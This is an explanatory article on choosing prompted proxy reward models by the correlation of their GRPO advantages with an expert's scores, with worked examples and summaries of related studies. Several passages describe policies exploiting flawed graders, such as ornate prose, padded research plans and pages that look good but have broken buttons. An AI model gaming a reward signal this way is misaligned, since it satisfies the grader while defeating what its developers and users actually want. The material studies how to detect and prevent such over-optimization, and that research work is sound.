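# Choosing Proxy Reward Models by Their Agreement with Expert Judgements

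## What is a proxy reward model, and why must one be chosen?

A proxy reward model is a program that scores a language model's outputs during training, in place of a judge whose time is too scarce. The proxy is usually a language model itself, prompted with written instructions on what to look for. The scarce judge may be a novelist, a senior researcher, or a larger and more expensive model. Developers use proxies when they want to train a model on work that only an expert can assess. The same method can produce any number of proxies, so developers must choose one. Ye and Benton (May 2026) trained models under these conditions to write short stories and plan research experiments, and they propose a rule for making that choice.

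### How scores change a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by trial and reward. At every point in a text, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training changes those probabilities.

In each training step, the policy receives a prompt, such as a request for a thousand-word story about a lighthouse, and writes several responses. These differ because the policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A grader gives each response a number, the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The next step uses new prompts and the slightly changed policy, and a run repeats this process for hundreds or thousands of steps.

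The method that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematical problems. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings. The outcome of the comparison is the advantage:

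advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four stories with scores of 53, 55, 61 and 71 have a mean score of 60. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 25, 1 and 121, which average 49, so the standard deviation is 7.

| Story | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | −7 | −1.00 |
| B | 55 | −5 | −0.71 |
| C | 61 | +1 | +0.14 |
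| D | 71 | +11 | +1.57 |

Every token of a story gets that story's advantage, so the update pushes the policy hard towards D, barely affects C and pushes it away from A and B. *COPO* (2025) describes the direction of the update as depending on relative ranking within the group. In this example, a lenient grader that added 20 points to every story would produce the same advantages, because the mean would also rise by 20. GRPO is therefore unaffected by a grader's general severity and depends on how the grader orders and spaces responses to the same prompt. If all four stories got the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) attributes this kind of stagnation to responses that are too much alike.

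### Work that only an expert can assess

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a rule that checks whether the final answer matches the reference or whether the program passes its tests. Such a check takes almost no compute and does not become less reliable as it scores more responses.

Short stories and research plans have no answer key. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) points out that reinforcement learning on research plans therefore lacks the critic it requires. One could test each plan by running its experiments, but *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025), which also trained models to write research plans, rules this out as too slow and expensive. That leaves the judgement of someone who knows the field.

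That opinion takes time and money. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers in language processing reviewed research ideas that averaged roughly 900 to 1,200 words. Each review took 32 minutes on average and paid $25. Ye and Benton's short-story runs sample eight responses to each of eight prompts at every step, 64 in all, so a run of 1,600 steps uses 102,400 responses. At 32 minutes and $25 each, 100,000 expert reviews would take about 53,000 hours, or some thirty years for one person who works 1,800 hours a year, and cost $2.5 million.

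Hiring more reviewers can shorten each step, but the steps must still run one after another, because the responses for each step do not exist until the previous step is over. With 64 reviewers, one for each response, 1,600 steps of 32 minutes would still take about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks, even if no reviewer were ever late.

Actual studies collect far fewer expert judgements. The reviewers of research ideas wrote 298 reviews in total. Goel and colleagues had 25 experts compare plans for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal and each comparison took 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. They did this once, at the end of the project, and used no human experts in training.

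### The proxy and how it fails

The expert reward is the score given by the trusted but scarce judge. In experiments, a strong language model often provides this score because human experts would be too expensive; Ye and Benton used versions of Claude Opus. However, models can judge differently from human experts. When Goel and colleagues compared the majority vote of three leading models with the consensus of their human experts, Cohen's kappa was only 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

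The proxy reward model, or grader, is the cheaper model together with its prompt. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the model was a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It checked each research plan item by item against seven general guidelines and a rubric of ten criteria drawn from a published paper. A plan that satisfied six of the ten rubric items earned 0.6, and one that broke the length limit lost a full point. For training purposes, the same model with a different prompt is a different grader. Small models were too lenient when given only the rubric, so the researchers had the grader list a plan's weaknesses first, which brought its scores closer to those of a stronger model.

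Suppose the table shows the expert's scores for the four stories, and a proxy swaps the scores of A and D. Story A now has an advantage of +1.57, so the update makes the expert's least favourite story more probable. Random errors like this slow progress but tend to cancel out over many groups. But if the proxy consistently overrates ornate prose, each update pushes the policy a little further towards it, until the policy writes stories that the proxy scores highly and the expert strongly dislikes.

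Over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the expert reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by putting a reward model with six billion parameters in the place of the human. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of responses served as data for training and testing smaller proxies, and the researchers then optimized policies against those proxies. The score from the large model, which they call the gold reward, first rose and later declined. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

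R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.4, when d is 2.7. Halve β and the peak moves out to d = 20, at a height of about 5. Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxies of all sizes, so that the differences between proxies lay in β. This is awkward for anyone who wants to judge a proxy in advance, since β governs how the proxy holds up late in a run, after the policy has changed.

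More expert data improves the proxy, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. If K is large enough not to limit the gain, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 29 percent. Their experiments fit the formula closely, but they used proxies trained on comparisons, and it is unclear how well the result applies to a grader that works from a prompt.

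Prompted graders also run into this problem. In the research-plan study, the grader's scores kept improving throughout training, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from them at about step 120. On one guideline, whether a plan uses money and effort efficiently, the grader's scores rose while the stronger model's fell. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the grader's scores. They used the policy from step 100 as their main model.

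Researchers can compare proxies by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the improvement from training directly on expert rewards that a cheaper method achieves. Suppose an expert gives a policy's stories an average of 40 points before training and 70 after a run in which the expert scored every response. If a run against a proxy raises the average to 52 instead, it has recovered 12 of the 30 points, a PGR of 40 percent. If that run continues into over-optimization and the average falls to 37, the PGR is −10 percent, so it matters a good deal when in the run PGR is measured. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for the related problem of supervising strong models with weak ones, and they measured the gap from the weak supervisor's performance. Ye and Benton measure it from the policy's performance before training, as in the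 example above.

The 70 in that example comes from the run that no real project can afford. PGR can therefore be measured only in experiments where a model stands in for the expert, and a developer with human experts has to choose a grader without it.

### One recipe, many graders

If a developer asks a language model twenty times to write a rubric from the same handful of expert critiques, it can produce twenty different rubrics. Each one turns the same cheap model into a different grader, and all twenty may look sensible.

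The most direct way to find the best proxy reward model is to train a policy against each candidate and have the experts judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, treat a full training run as the gold standard for testing a reward model but call it "prohibitively expensive". At 100,000 responses per run, testing twenty candidates means generating and grading two million responses. The experts must then score the output of twenty trained policies. Even then, the best candidate might remain unclear, because Ye and Benton saw sizeable differences between runs that differed only in their random seed.

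So people look for something that takes less compute. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three graders and describes training a separate policy with each as the strongest test. Because that would take several full runs, it instead uses a knockout tournament in which each grader picks a winner from eight responses to the same prompt, and a stronger model assesses the winners. This tests the grader's choices between responses, but not the weak spots that emerge when a policy adapts to the grader.

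*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a simpler test. The researchers had five candidate language models judge 40 responses from the policy before any training, then computed the Pearson correlation between each candidate's judgements and a set of reference judgements. (The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.) A Qwen model did best, averaging 0.714 over five kinds of judgement, and became the grader in all later experiments. Nobody trained a policy against the other four, so we can't tell whether the choice helped.

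Such a test is attractive because the amount of expert work does not grow with the number of candidates. Suppose experts score 1,000 responses. At the rates for reviewing research ideas, this takes about 530 hours and costs about $25,000, which is expensive, but the developer pays it only once. Each of the twenty graders then scores the same 1,000 responses. These 20,000 gradings are cheap, and adding a twenty-first grader would require no more expert time. The developer also learns how well each grader agrees with the experts before training starts.

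Ye and Benton advise choosing, from several proxy reward models made by similar procedures, the one whose scores agree best with the expert's. They measure agreement mainly by the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's, and they base the advice on training runs against graders that agreed with the expert to different degrees. The advice applies to a choice among twenty rubrics from one rubric-writing prompt, or among several few-shot prompts (which show the grader complete examples of the expert's grading), but not to a choice between a rubric and a grader fine-tuned on thousands of expert critiques, even if one of the two has the higher correlation.

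## How are the candidate graders made, and how much do they differ?

The candidate graders in the main experiments differ only in their prompts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use the same model as policy and grader: Qwen3-8B for short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 for research plans. Given only the instructions the expert receives, this model already gives scores that correlate positively with the expert's. They try to raise that correlation by writing better prompts, without changing the grader's weights.

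### From critiques to a reward

Each round of the procedure starts with new responses from the policy, some to training prompts and some to validation prompts. The expert writes a critique of each response, ending with a score out of 100. The critiques of the training responses are used to write grading prompts, which are then tested on the validation responses.

Ye and Benton generate a grading prompt from a few of the training critiques and have the small model grade the validation responses with it. They measure agreement by computing the correlation between the small model's advantages and the expert's within each validation prompt, then averaging over those prompts. They repeat this twenty times for stories and ten times for research plans, and combine the three grading prompts with the highest agreement into one grader.

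The policy trains against this grader for 50 steps, and then the expert scores 100 new responses. If the average score has dropped by at least one standard deviation, a new round begins with new critiques and new prompts. Otherwise, training continues for another 50 steps.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
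| Validation responses | 800 (50 prompts, 16 each) | 960 (60 prompts, 16 each) |
| Candidate prompts | 20 | 10 |
| Prompts kept | 3 | 3 |
| Gradings averaged per response | 6 | 3 |

Every candidate grades the same validation responses, so the expert scores 800 stories whether there are twenty candidates or two hundred. The critiques used in the rubrics add little to this, since even ten separate critiques for each of the twenty rubrics would total only 200. Ye and Benton spent most of their expert samples on choosing between graders and watching for over-optimization. However, searching more candidates makes it more likely that the top one ranks first by luck.

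Agreement among several cheap judges may not be enough to choose a rubric without the 800 expert scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the contested clauses of existing rubrics without using human labels, and the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with humans. Agreement between judges can still help. The same paper cites CalibratedRubric, a method that comes closer to human labels by discarding rubric items on which judges disagree. But judges can also agree because they share a superficial habit, which a developer can detect only by comparing their scores with the expert's.

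The last row of the table concerns noise. A language model that grades the same story twice will often give two different scores, and averaging several gradings evens this out. Suppose the grader's average scores for stories on one topic have variance v, and each single grading adds random noise with variance s². If the noise-free scores would correlate with the expert's at r, the average of n gradings correlates at

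r × √( v / (v + s²/n) )

With r = 0.6 and noise as large as the real differences (s² = v), one grading gives a correlation of 0.42 and six give 0.56, about three quarters of the improvement possible with unlimited regrading. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, also treat repeated grading as noise reduction and find that small models gain the most from it. Repeated grading and task-specific criteria together raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 13.5 percentage points, to as much as 85.8 percent. Regrading does not correct a consistent bias, such as overrating ornate prose.

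Combining three prompts can help with such a fault if the other two don't share it. It is less clear that combining helps when the graders are very different. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with five language models as judges. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. They got better results from an average that gave more weight to confident judges and skipped responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. Ye and Benton average over prompts that have all passed the same test on the same model, so a poor grader is less likely to make the average worse.

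### What goes into a grading prompt

To make a rubric, Ye and Benton give the strong model that plays the expert ten graded examples. Each contains the task, the policy's response, and the full reasoning and score from both the expert and the small model. They include the small model's reasoning because the rubric has to correct that particular grader. If the small model already notices clichés but doesn't mark down plots that make no sense, the rubric should focus on plots.

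For stories, the instructions give the strong model four steps. It analyses where the two graders' judgements differ, brainstorms criteria and their weights, refines these into a rubric with exact scoring rules, and writes a complete grading prompt with placeholders for the task and the story. The rubric must explain how to score every item and add up the total, so that a weak grader can follow it easily. It must not mention that the aim is to imitate an expert.

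The instructions also tell the strong model to focus on relative differences: "what makes story X deserve a higher score than story Y?" They forbid general advice on the range of scores and explain that the two graders need to agree on advantage rather than absolute reward. This is because GRPO ignores how harsh a grader is overall.

*CogEvol* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model that generates learning environments, had the same issue. Under its earlier judge prompts, a baseline model's pages averaged above 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, so good and mediocre pages got nearly the same reward. The developers compared candidate prompts by their agreement with human ratings and adopted prompts that spread the scores out, which also improved the correlation. On 128 pages rated by humans, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25, so the grader was still very lenient,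 but that matters less than whether its scores separate good pages from mediocre ones.

Ye and Benton liken their method to an expert writing the rubric by hand. But a model can write twenty rubrics with little compute, while a novelist would need weeks. With human experts, a wide search over rubrics is therefore practical only if a model writes them from the experts' critiques.

A few-shot prompt shows the small model five complete gradings by the expert instead of rules. Ye and Benton arranged these examples in two ways. One puts all five in a single message, above the story to be graded. The other presents them as earlier turns of a conversation, as if the small model had already graded five stories in the expert's manner. Either way, the small model must infer what the examples have in common. The prompts are also long, because five stories of 1,000 words add 5,000 words to every grading,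 not counting the critiques.

Both kinds of prompt apply one standard to all tasks. Ye and Benton also tried per-task prompts, in which every story topic or research proposal has its own rubric or few-shot examples, made from two, four or six expert gradings. A story about a lighthouse, for example, is then judged against other lighthouse stories that the expert graded. This takes much more expert time. At two gradings per topic, the 500 training topics need 1,000 gradings per round, while a shared rubric needs ten plus the validation set. Ye and Benton did not search over candidates here. Choosing a prompt separately for each topic would have required further expert scores on 16 responses per topic, or 8,000 scores in total.

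### How far apart the candidates are

Agreement with the expert varies by about 0.1 in either direction between prompts of the same kind. For example, if the typical rubric had a correlation of 0.5 with the expert, the candidates would range from about 0.4 to 0.6. Some of this variation is measurement error, but Ye and Benton consider it large enough to make the search worthwhile.

A difference of this size is plausible in light of work on essay grading. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, kept the human scores fixed and varied how they presented a rubric to two models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These are the results for the criterion "word choice" on one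 of the essay tasks:

| Presentation of the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 0.439 | 0.527 |
| One request per criterion | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| One request per criterion, with examples and context | 0.554 | 0.507 |

Adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement by about 0.1 and lowered Llama's by 0.04, and both changes were statistically significant. On another essay task, GPT-4o's agreement on the criterion "content" hardly changed, from 0.696 with all criteria in one request to 0.698 with examples and context. But splitting the request raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 when it judged how well a response followed instructions. These results aren't directly comparable with Ye and Benton's, because Huynh and colleagues made deliberate edits, whereas Ye and Benton's twenty rubrics are repeated draws from one recipe, and because tau and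 Pearson correlations are on different scales. Huynh and colleagues' study still suggests that one can't predict from reading a rubric how well a given model will grade with it.

Perhaps the differences between rubrics come from the examples, and a better choice of examples would make a good rubric more likely. Ye and Benton tested this with Qwen3-8B and a pool of around 100 training stories. They compared three ways of choosing the stories that went into the prompt:

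- at random;
- by variance, where the small model graded each story ten times and the stories with the largest spread relative to their mean went into the prompt;
- by disagreement, where the prompt got the stories whose advantages under the small model and the expert were furthest apart.

Neither targeted method produced better agreement than random choice, either at the start of training or after the policy had changed. Two prompts made from the same stories differed more than the averages of the three methods did. Much of the variation seems to arise when the strong model writes the rubric, which would explain why asking it again is more useful than giving it more carefully chosen examples. Choosing by disagreement also requires the expert to grade the whole pool before anyone can tell which stories are in dispute. The test covers only one small model and one kind of writing, so the choice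 of examples may still matter in other settings.

### Training a model to write the rubric

Besides picking the best of twenty rubrics, one can train the model that writes them to write better ones, using agreement as the reward. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). Their target was a reward model trained on human preferences between chat responses, and they wanted a rubric that described what that model had learned.

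For each pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the reward model gives a probability p that y₁ is better. A language model that follows the rubric, the judge, gives its own probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two as small as possible:

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is 0.9, a judge that outputs 0.9 incurs no penalty, one that outputs 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.23 (with natural logarithms), and one that outputs 0.1 incurs 1.76. Pairwise accuracy would treat 0.6 and 0.9 as equally correct, but this objective favors 0.9 because it matches the reward model's confidence. Near-ties add little to the penalty. For example, if p is 0.5, an output of 0.6 adds only 0.02.

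Training repeats four steps:

1. The rubric writer, a language model, produces a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the match with the reward model's probabilities becomes the rubric's score.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like those that scored well.
4. A review of the latest attempts goes into a rewritten prompt for the writer, with notes on what worked and what failed.

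Ye and Benton's search amounts to doing the first two steps once, while ARGO's loop ran for about 1,000 steps. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, the rubrics from the first 200 steps had many overrides, such as a rule that an invented citation caps the overall score at 3. Rubrics from the next 400 steps mostly used percentage weights. After step 600, most of the caps and weights were gone, and the judge chose how to combine the criteria. Agreement on held-out pairs rose sharply at two points in the run, and Sodhi and colleagues attribute better generalization to the simpler scoring.

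This is in tension with Ye and Benton's instructions, which require exact scoring rules for every item. ARGO's judge was a reasoning model, and a model with eight billion parameters may need more help with the arithmetic. Still, a developer who generates twenty rubrics could ask for a few plain ones and use the validation scores to choose among them all.

Sodhi and colleagues also trained rubrics directly on ordinary users' choices instead of the reward model's probabilities. These rubrics reached about 64 percent held-out accuracy, compared with about 76 percent for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. The researchers suspect that the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices. This is plausible, but the gap does not show that the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels are closer to what users want. If both sets were scored against the reward model's labels, those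 rubrics had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of label. If each set was scored against its own kind of label, noise in the users' choices limited the score of the rubrics trained on them.

ARGO also differs from the expert's case in that a reward model can label as many pairs as the optimization needs. Similar methods also rely on large sets of preferences. In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) reward a rubric writer when a separate model uses the writer's rubric to pick the preferred answer. With about 50,000 training samples, this raised accuracy on a vision-language benchmark from 72.2 to 75.2 percent. The same method could reuse an expert's 800 scores, but hundreds of updates on the same 800 stories would probably produce rubrics that fit those stories and not new ones.

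Optimizing a rubric to match a reward model also copies the model's faults. One of ARGO's rubrics for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences values concrete answers highly even when they contain minor inaccuracies. Another reward model, which compared web pages, preferred a page with an attractive layout but broken buttons. Sodhi and colleagues look for such faults because they want to see what a reward model has learned, but using the rubric as a training reward would teach the fault to the policy. A rubric can also separate good responses from bad ones without describing what the task requires, so *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which trains its rubric writer to score the preferred of two responses higher, measures fidelity to the task separately. Sodhi and colleagues did not train policies against ARGO's rubrics and leave such tests to future work.

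### When two procedures are similar

Ye and Benton limit their advice to graders "created using similar procedures" but do not define "similar". The safest reading is that two graders qualify if rerunning the procedure that made one could have produced the other. Such graders share the grading model, the kind of prompt, the model that wrote the prompt, the instructions given to that model, the number of expert examples and the number of gradings averaged.

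Each of these can change agreement, or what agreement means, for reasons unrelated to a rubric's quality. In the noise example above, averaging six gradings raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.56 although the rubric stayed the same. If one candidate's gradings are averaged and another's are not, comparing the two reveals little about their rubrics. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the grading model produced a substantial spread in the trained models' results. In Ye and Benton's experiments, few-shot prompts could reach high agreement and still be over-optimized sooner than rubrics were.

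Some differences between graders are probably harmless. The method of choosing examples had no visible effect on agreement, so rubrics made from random stories and rubrics made from disputed ones can reasonably be compared in the same batch. It is less clear whether graders given few-shot examples in one message belong in the same batch as graders given the same examples as earlier turns.

Developers sometimes want to use graders of different kinds. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates ten single-criterion graders, five rubrics, one few-shot prompt and one prompt tuned by an optimizer, and adds existing metrics from a library of 48. Using fewer than 100 human ratings in all, it then fits a regression that weights the most useful of these to predict human ratings, rather than choosing a single one. For product descriptions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader, the combination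 had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, against 0.27 for a single judge given the instructions written for human raters. But for travel plans, with GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was −0.03 for the combination and 0.20 for the single judge, both with wide margins of error. The weights reflect how well each grader predicts ratings of existing outputs, so they don't show which graders a policy would learn to exploit.

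Using one recipe also has a drawback, because the resulting graders may all miss the same thing. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that repeatedly generating rubrics from a single point of view makes them look more varied but leaves that view's biases in place. In their example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. An ordinary rubric rewards listing all the companies. When the rubric writer also takes on roles such as domain expert and educator, the rubric rewards admitting that the request is impractical and narrowing it down. With Qwen2.5-7B as writer and judge, mixing roles raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

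The rubric writers in that study had no expert critiques to work from, whereas Ye and Benton's had ten. At least some of twenty rubrics will probably cover a weakness that the critiques mention, but all twenty may well omit one that no critique mentions. A search that only compares the rubrics with each other cannot add the missing weakness.

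## How is agreement measured, and why should it predict training gains?

Once the expert and twenty graders have scored the same 800 stories, the developer needs a single number for each grader. The measure that Ye and Benton use, the advantage correlation, has this formula:

ρ = mean over prompts of [ mean(A_expert × A_proxy) / (σ(A_expert) × σ(A_proxy)) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation within a prompt. The fraction is the Pearson correlation for that prompt, since advantages already have a mean of zero. In the earlier example of four stories, a proxy swapped the scores of A and D. The products of the two graders' differences from the mean are −77, 25, 1 and −77, which sum to −128. Dividing by 196, the sum of squared differences for either grader, gives a correlation of −0.65.

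Pearson correlation and GRPO's advantages both stay the same when a grader adds the same number of points to every score or doubles every score. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses Pearson correlation because such changes do not affect what a reward function favours.

### Across prompts and within them

A simpler measure pools all the responses and correlates their raw scores. This can favour the wrong grader, as an example with two prompts and three responses to each shows:

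| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Raw correlation | Advantage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30, 40, 50 | 70, 80, 90 | | |
| Grader A | 50, 40, 30 | 90, 80, 70 | +0.71 | −1 |
| Grader B | 70, 80, 90 | 30, 40, 50 | −0.71 | +1 |

Grader A scores the responses to prompt 2 higher than those to prompt 1, as the expert does, and its raw correlation with the expert comes entirely from this difference between prompts. Within each prompt, it ranks the responses in the reverse of the expert's order, so training against it would make the expert's least favourite responses more probable. Grader B scores the responses to prompt 1 higher than those to prompt 2, but GRPO never compares responses to different prompts. B's advantages are therefore identical to the expert's, and training against B would work as well as training against the expert's own scores.

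A grader that gave 40 to every response to prompt 1 and 80 to every response to prompt 2 would have a raw correlation of 0.93, and the policy would learn nothing from it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly proves that when a judge's score supplements another reward, it adds no information about which response is better if it is the same for every response in a group.

Something like this happens with real graders. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference labels for answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. Choosing among four answers by GPT-5's scores gave 21 percent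 of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given. Landesberg did not train a model on these scores, but GRPO also depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

### Ranks and pairs

Other measures of agreement use only the order of the scores. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation. Researchers can compute Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau, the measure from the essay-grading study, over all responses together or separately for each prompt. *Ties Matter* (2023) draws this distinction for metrics of translation quality. Switching to ranks doesn't fix the problem in the table. Over all six responses, Spearman's correlation is still +0.54 for A and −0.54 for B.

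Rank measures ignore the distances between scores, which affect a GRPO update. The expert gave the four stories 53, 55, 61 and 71. Suppose a proxy gives them 53, 69, 70 and 71. The order is the same, so both rank correlations are 1. But story B has an advantage of +0.44 under the proxy and −0.71 under the expert, so the update makes story B more probable even though the expert scored it below average. The Pearson correlation is only 0.65 because it takes the distances between scores into account.

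A single extreme score can dominate Pearson's correlation. Suppose there are sixteen stories on one topic, and one breaks off after a paragraph and gets 0 from both the proxy and the expert. The other fifteen average 60 from each grader with a standard deviation of 5, but the two sets of scores for these stories are uncorrelated. The correlation over all sixteen is still 0.90. Training on the proxy's scores can teach a policy to avoid broken stories, which is useful, but once the policy has stopped writing them, those scores can't help it improve further. A developer can check for this problem by also computing a rank correlation, which would be much lower in this example.

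Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that a grader ranks in the same order as the reference judge. Without ties, guessing yields 50 percent, and accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's tau, so the two measures carry the same information. A reversed pair counts as one error whether the expert's scores differ by one point or by forty. The result also depends on how ties are counted. On Landesberg's data, GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 67.6 percent of the pairs in which neither side had a tie, but on 55.2 percent when tied pairs were included and counted as half right.

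Benchmarks for reward models often use a stricter version, ranking accuracy, which requires the preferred response to outscore several others at once. With three others, guessing yields 25 percent, so figures from different benchmarks may not be comparable. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that the measure treats all ranking errors as equally harmful. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count an error if every dispreferred response scores below the policy's average proxy reward, because training will usually make such responses less probable anyway. For example, if the average is 60, a proxy that gives the expert's preferred story 40 and the other story 50 is counted as correct. That seems generous, because training also makes the preferred story less probable, but it makes sense if that story was mediocre and the policy can write better ones.

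### A small step against the proxy

Ye and Benton offer a first-order argument for why training against a proxy should raise the expert's scores. They treat a training step as so small that only effects proportional to its size matter.

The quantity to be raised is the expected expert reward J, the average score the expert would give if the policy answered every prompt many times:

J = E[ Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) ]

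Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and R is the expert's score. The sum runs over all possible responses, and E averages over prompts. A training step changes each probability by some amount Δπ. If the prompts and the expert's standards stay the same, J changes by exactly

ΔJ = E[ Σ Δπ(y|x) R(x, y) ]

Ye and Benton then assume that the step changes the probability of each response independently, in proportion to its proxy advantage:

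Δπ(y|x) ≈ η π(y|x) A_proxy(x, y)

The constant η is small and positive. With η = 0.1, a response with an advantage of +1 becomes a tenth more probable and one with −1 a tenth less. The probabilities still sum to one because the advantages average zero. Substituting this into the previous line gives

ΔJ ≈ η E[ Σ π(y|x) A_proxy(x, y) R(x, y) ]

A sum weighted by π is an average over responses that the policy actually writes, so a sample of scored responses is enough to estimate it. The last step subtracts the expert's mean score for each prompt from R. The result stays the same, since a constant times A_proxy averages zero within a prompt, but the reward becomes an advantage (not yet divided by its spread):

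ΔJ ≈ η × mean(A_expert × A_proxy)

The mean on the right is the inner product of the two sets of advantages. If it is positive, a small training step that optimizes the proxy reward should also raise the expert reward.

In the two-prompt example, suppose the policy writes each of the three responses to prompt 1 with probability 1/3. Grader A's advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training against grader A with η = 0.1 changes the probabilities to 37.4, 33.3 and 29.3 percent, and the expected expert reward falls from 40 to 39.2. Training against grader B instead raises it from 40 to 40.8.

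### What the argument assumes

Some of the assumptions are mild. The expert must apply the same standards before and after the step, and the validation prompts must resemble the training prompts. The step must also be small, because the prediction relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate as the step grows. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses the same approximation to predict another quantity. In that paper, an update multiplies a response's probability by e^(αA), before rescaling, and the proof replaces this factor with 1 + αA. The two are close when αA is 0.1 (1.105 and 1.1) but far apart when it is 1 (2.72 and 2).

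The assumption that each response moves independently, in proportion to its advantage, is much stronger. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that represents each response by a fixed list of features. The update to a response has two parts. The first is its advantage times its probability, so a high advantage does little for a rare response. The second comes from every other response, in proportion to that response's probability, its advantage, and how similar its features are to those of the response being updated.

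When some outputs are similar, training can lower the expert reward even though the correlation is positive. Suppose the first two of three stories are nearly identical in style and the third is quite different. The expert gives them 80, 50 and 50, and the proxy gives them 70, 40 and 70. The correlation is +0.5, so the argument implies a gain. But if the policy can hardly raise the probability of one of the similar stories without raising the other's, their average scores matter most. The proxy's average for the pair is 55, below its 70 for the third story, so the update makes the third story more likely. The expert reward then falls, because the expert's average for the pair is 65 and its score for the third story is only 50.

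A policy almost never writes the same 1,000-word story twice, so it can improve only if the effect of rewarding one story carries over to similar ones. The first-order argument is therefore most plausible when the expert gives similar scores to stories that the policy treats as similar.

### From inner product to correlation

The argument yields an inner product, but Ye and Benton rank graders by correlation. For any one prompt, the two are related by

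mean(A_expert × A_proxy) = σ_expert × σ_proxy × r

where r is the correlation within that prompt. Averaging r alone discards both spreads. The proxy's spread matters less in GRPO, which divides it out, although in methods without this division an accurate reward model with little spread can teach slowly, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found.

The expert's spread shows how much is at stake on each prompt. Suppose the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on one topic and 15 on another. Grader D has correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two topics, and grader E has 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an advantage correlation of 0.5. If the proxy's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, as in GRPO, the predicted gain is

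D: η × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15) / 2 = 3η

E: η × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 15) / 2 = 7η

Grader E is more than twice as useful because it agrees with the expert on the topic where the expert sees large differences.

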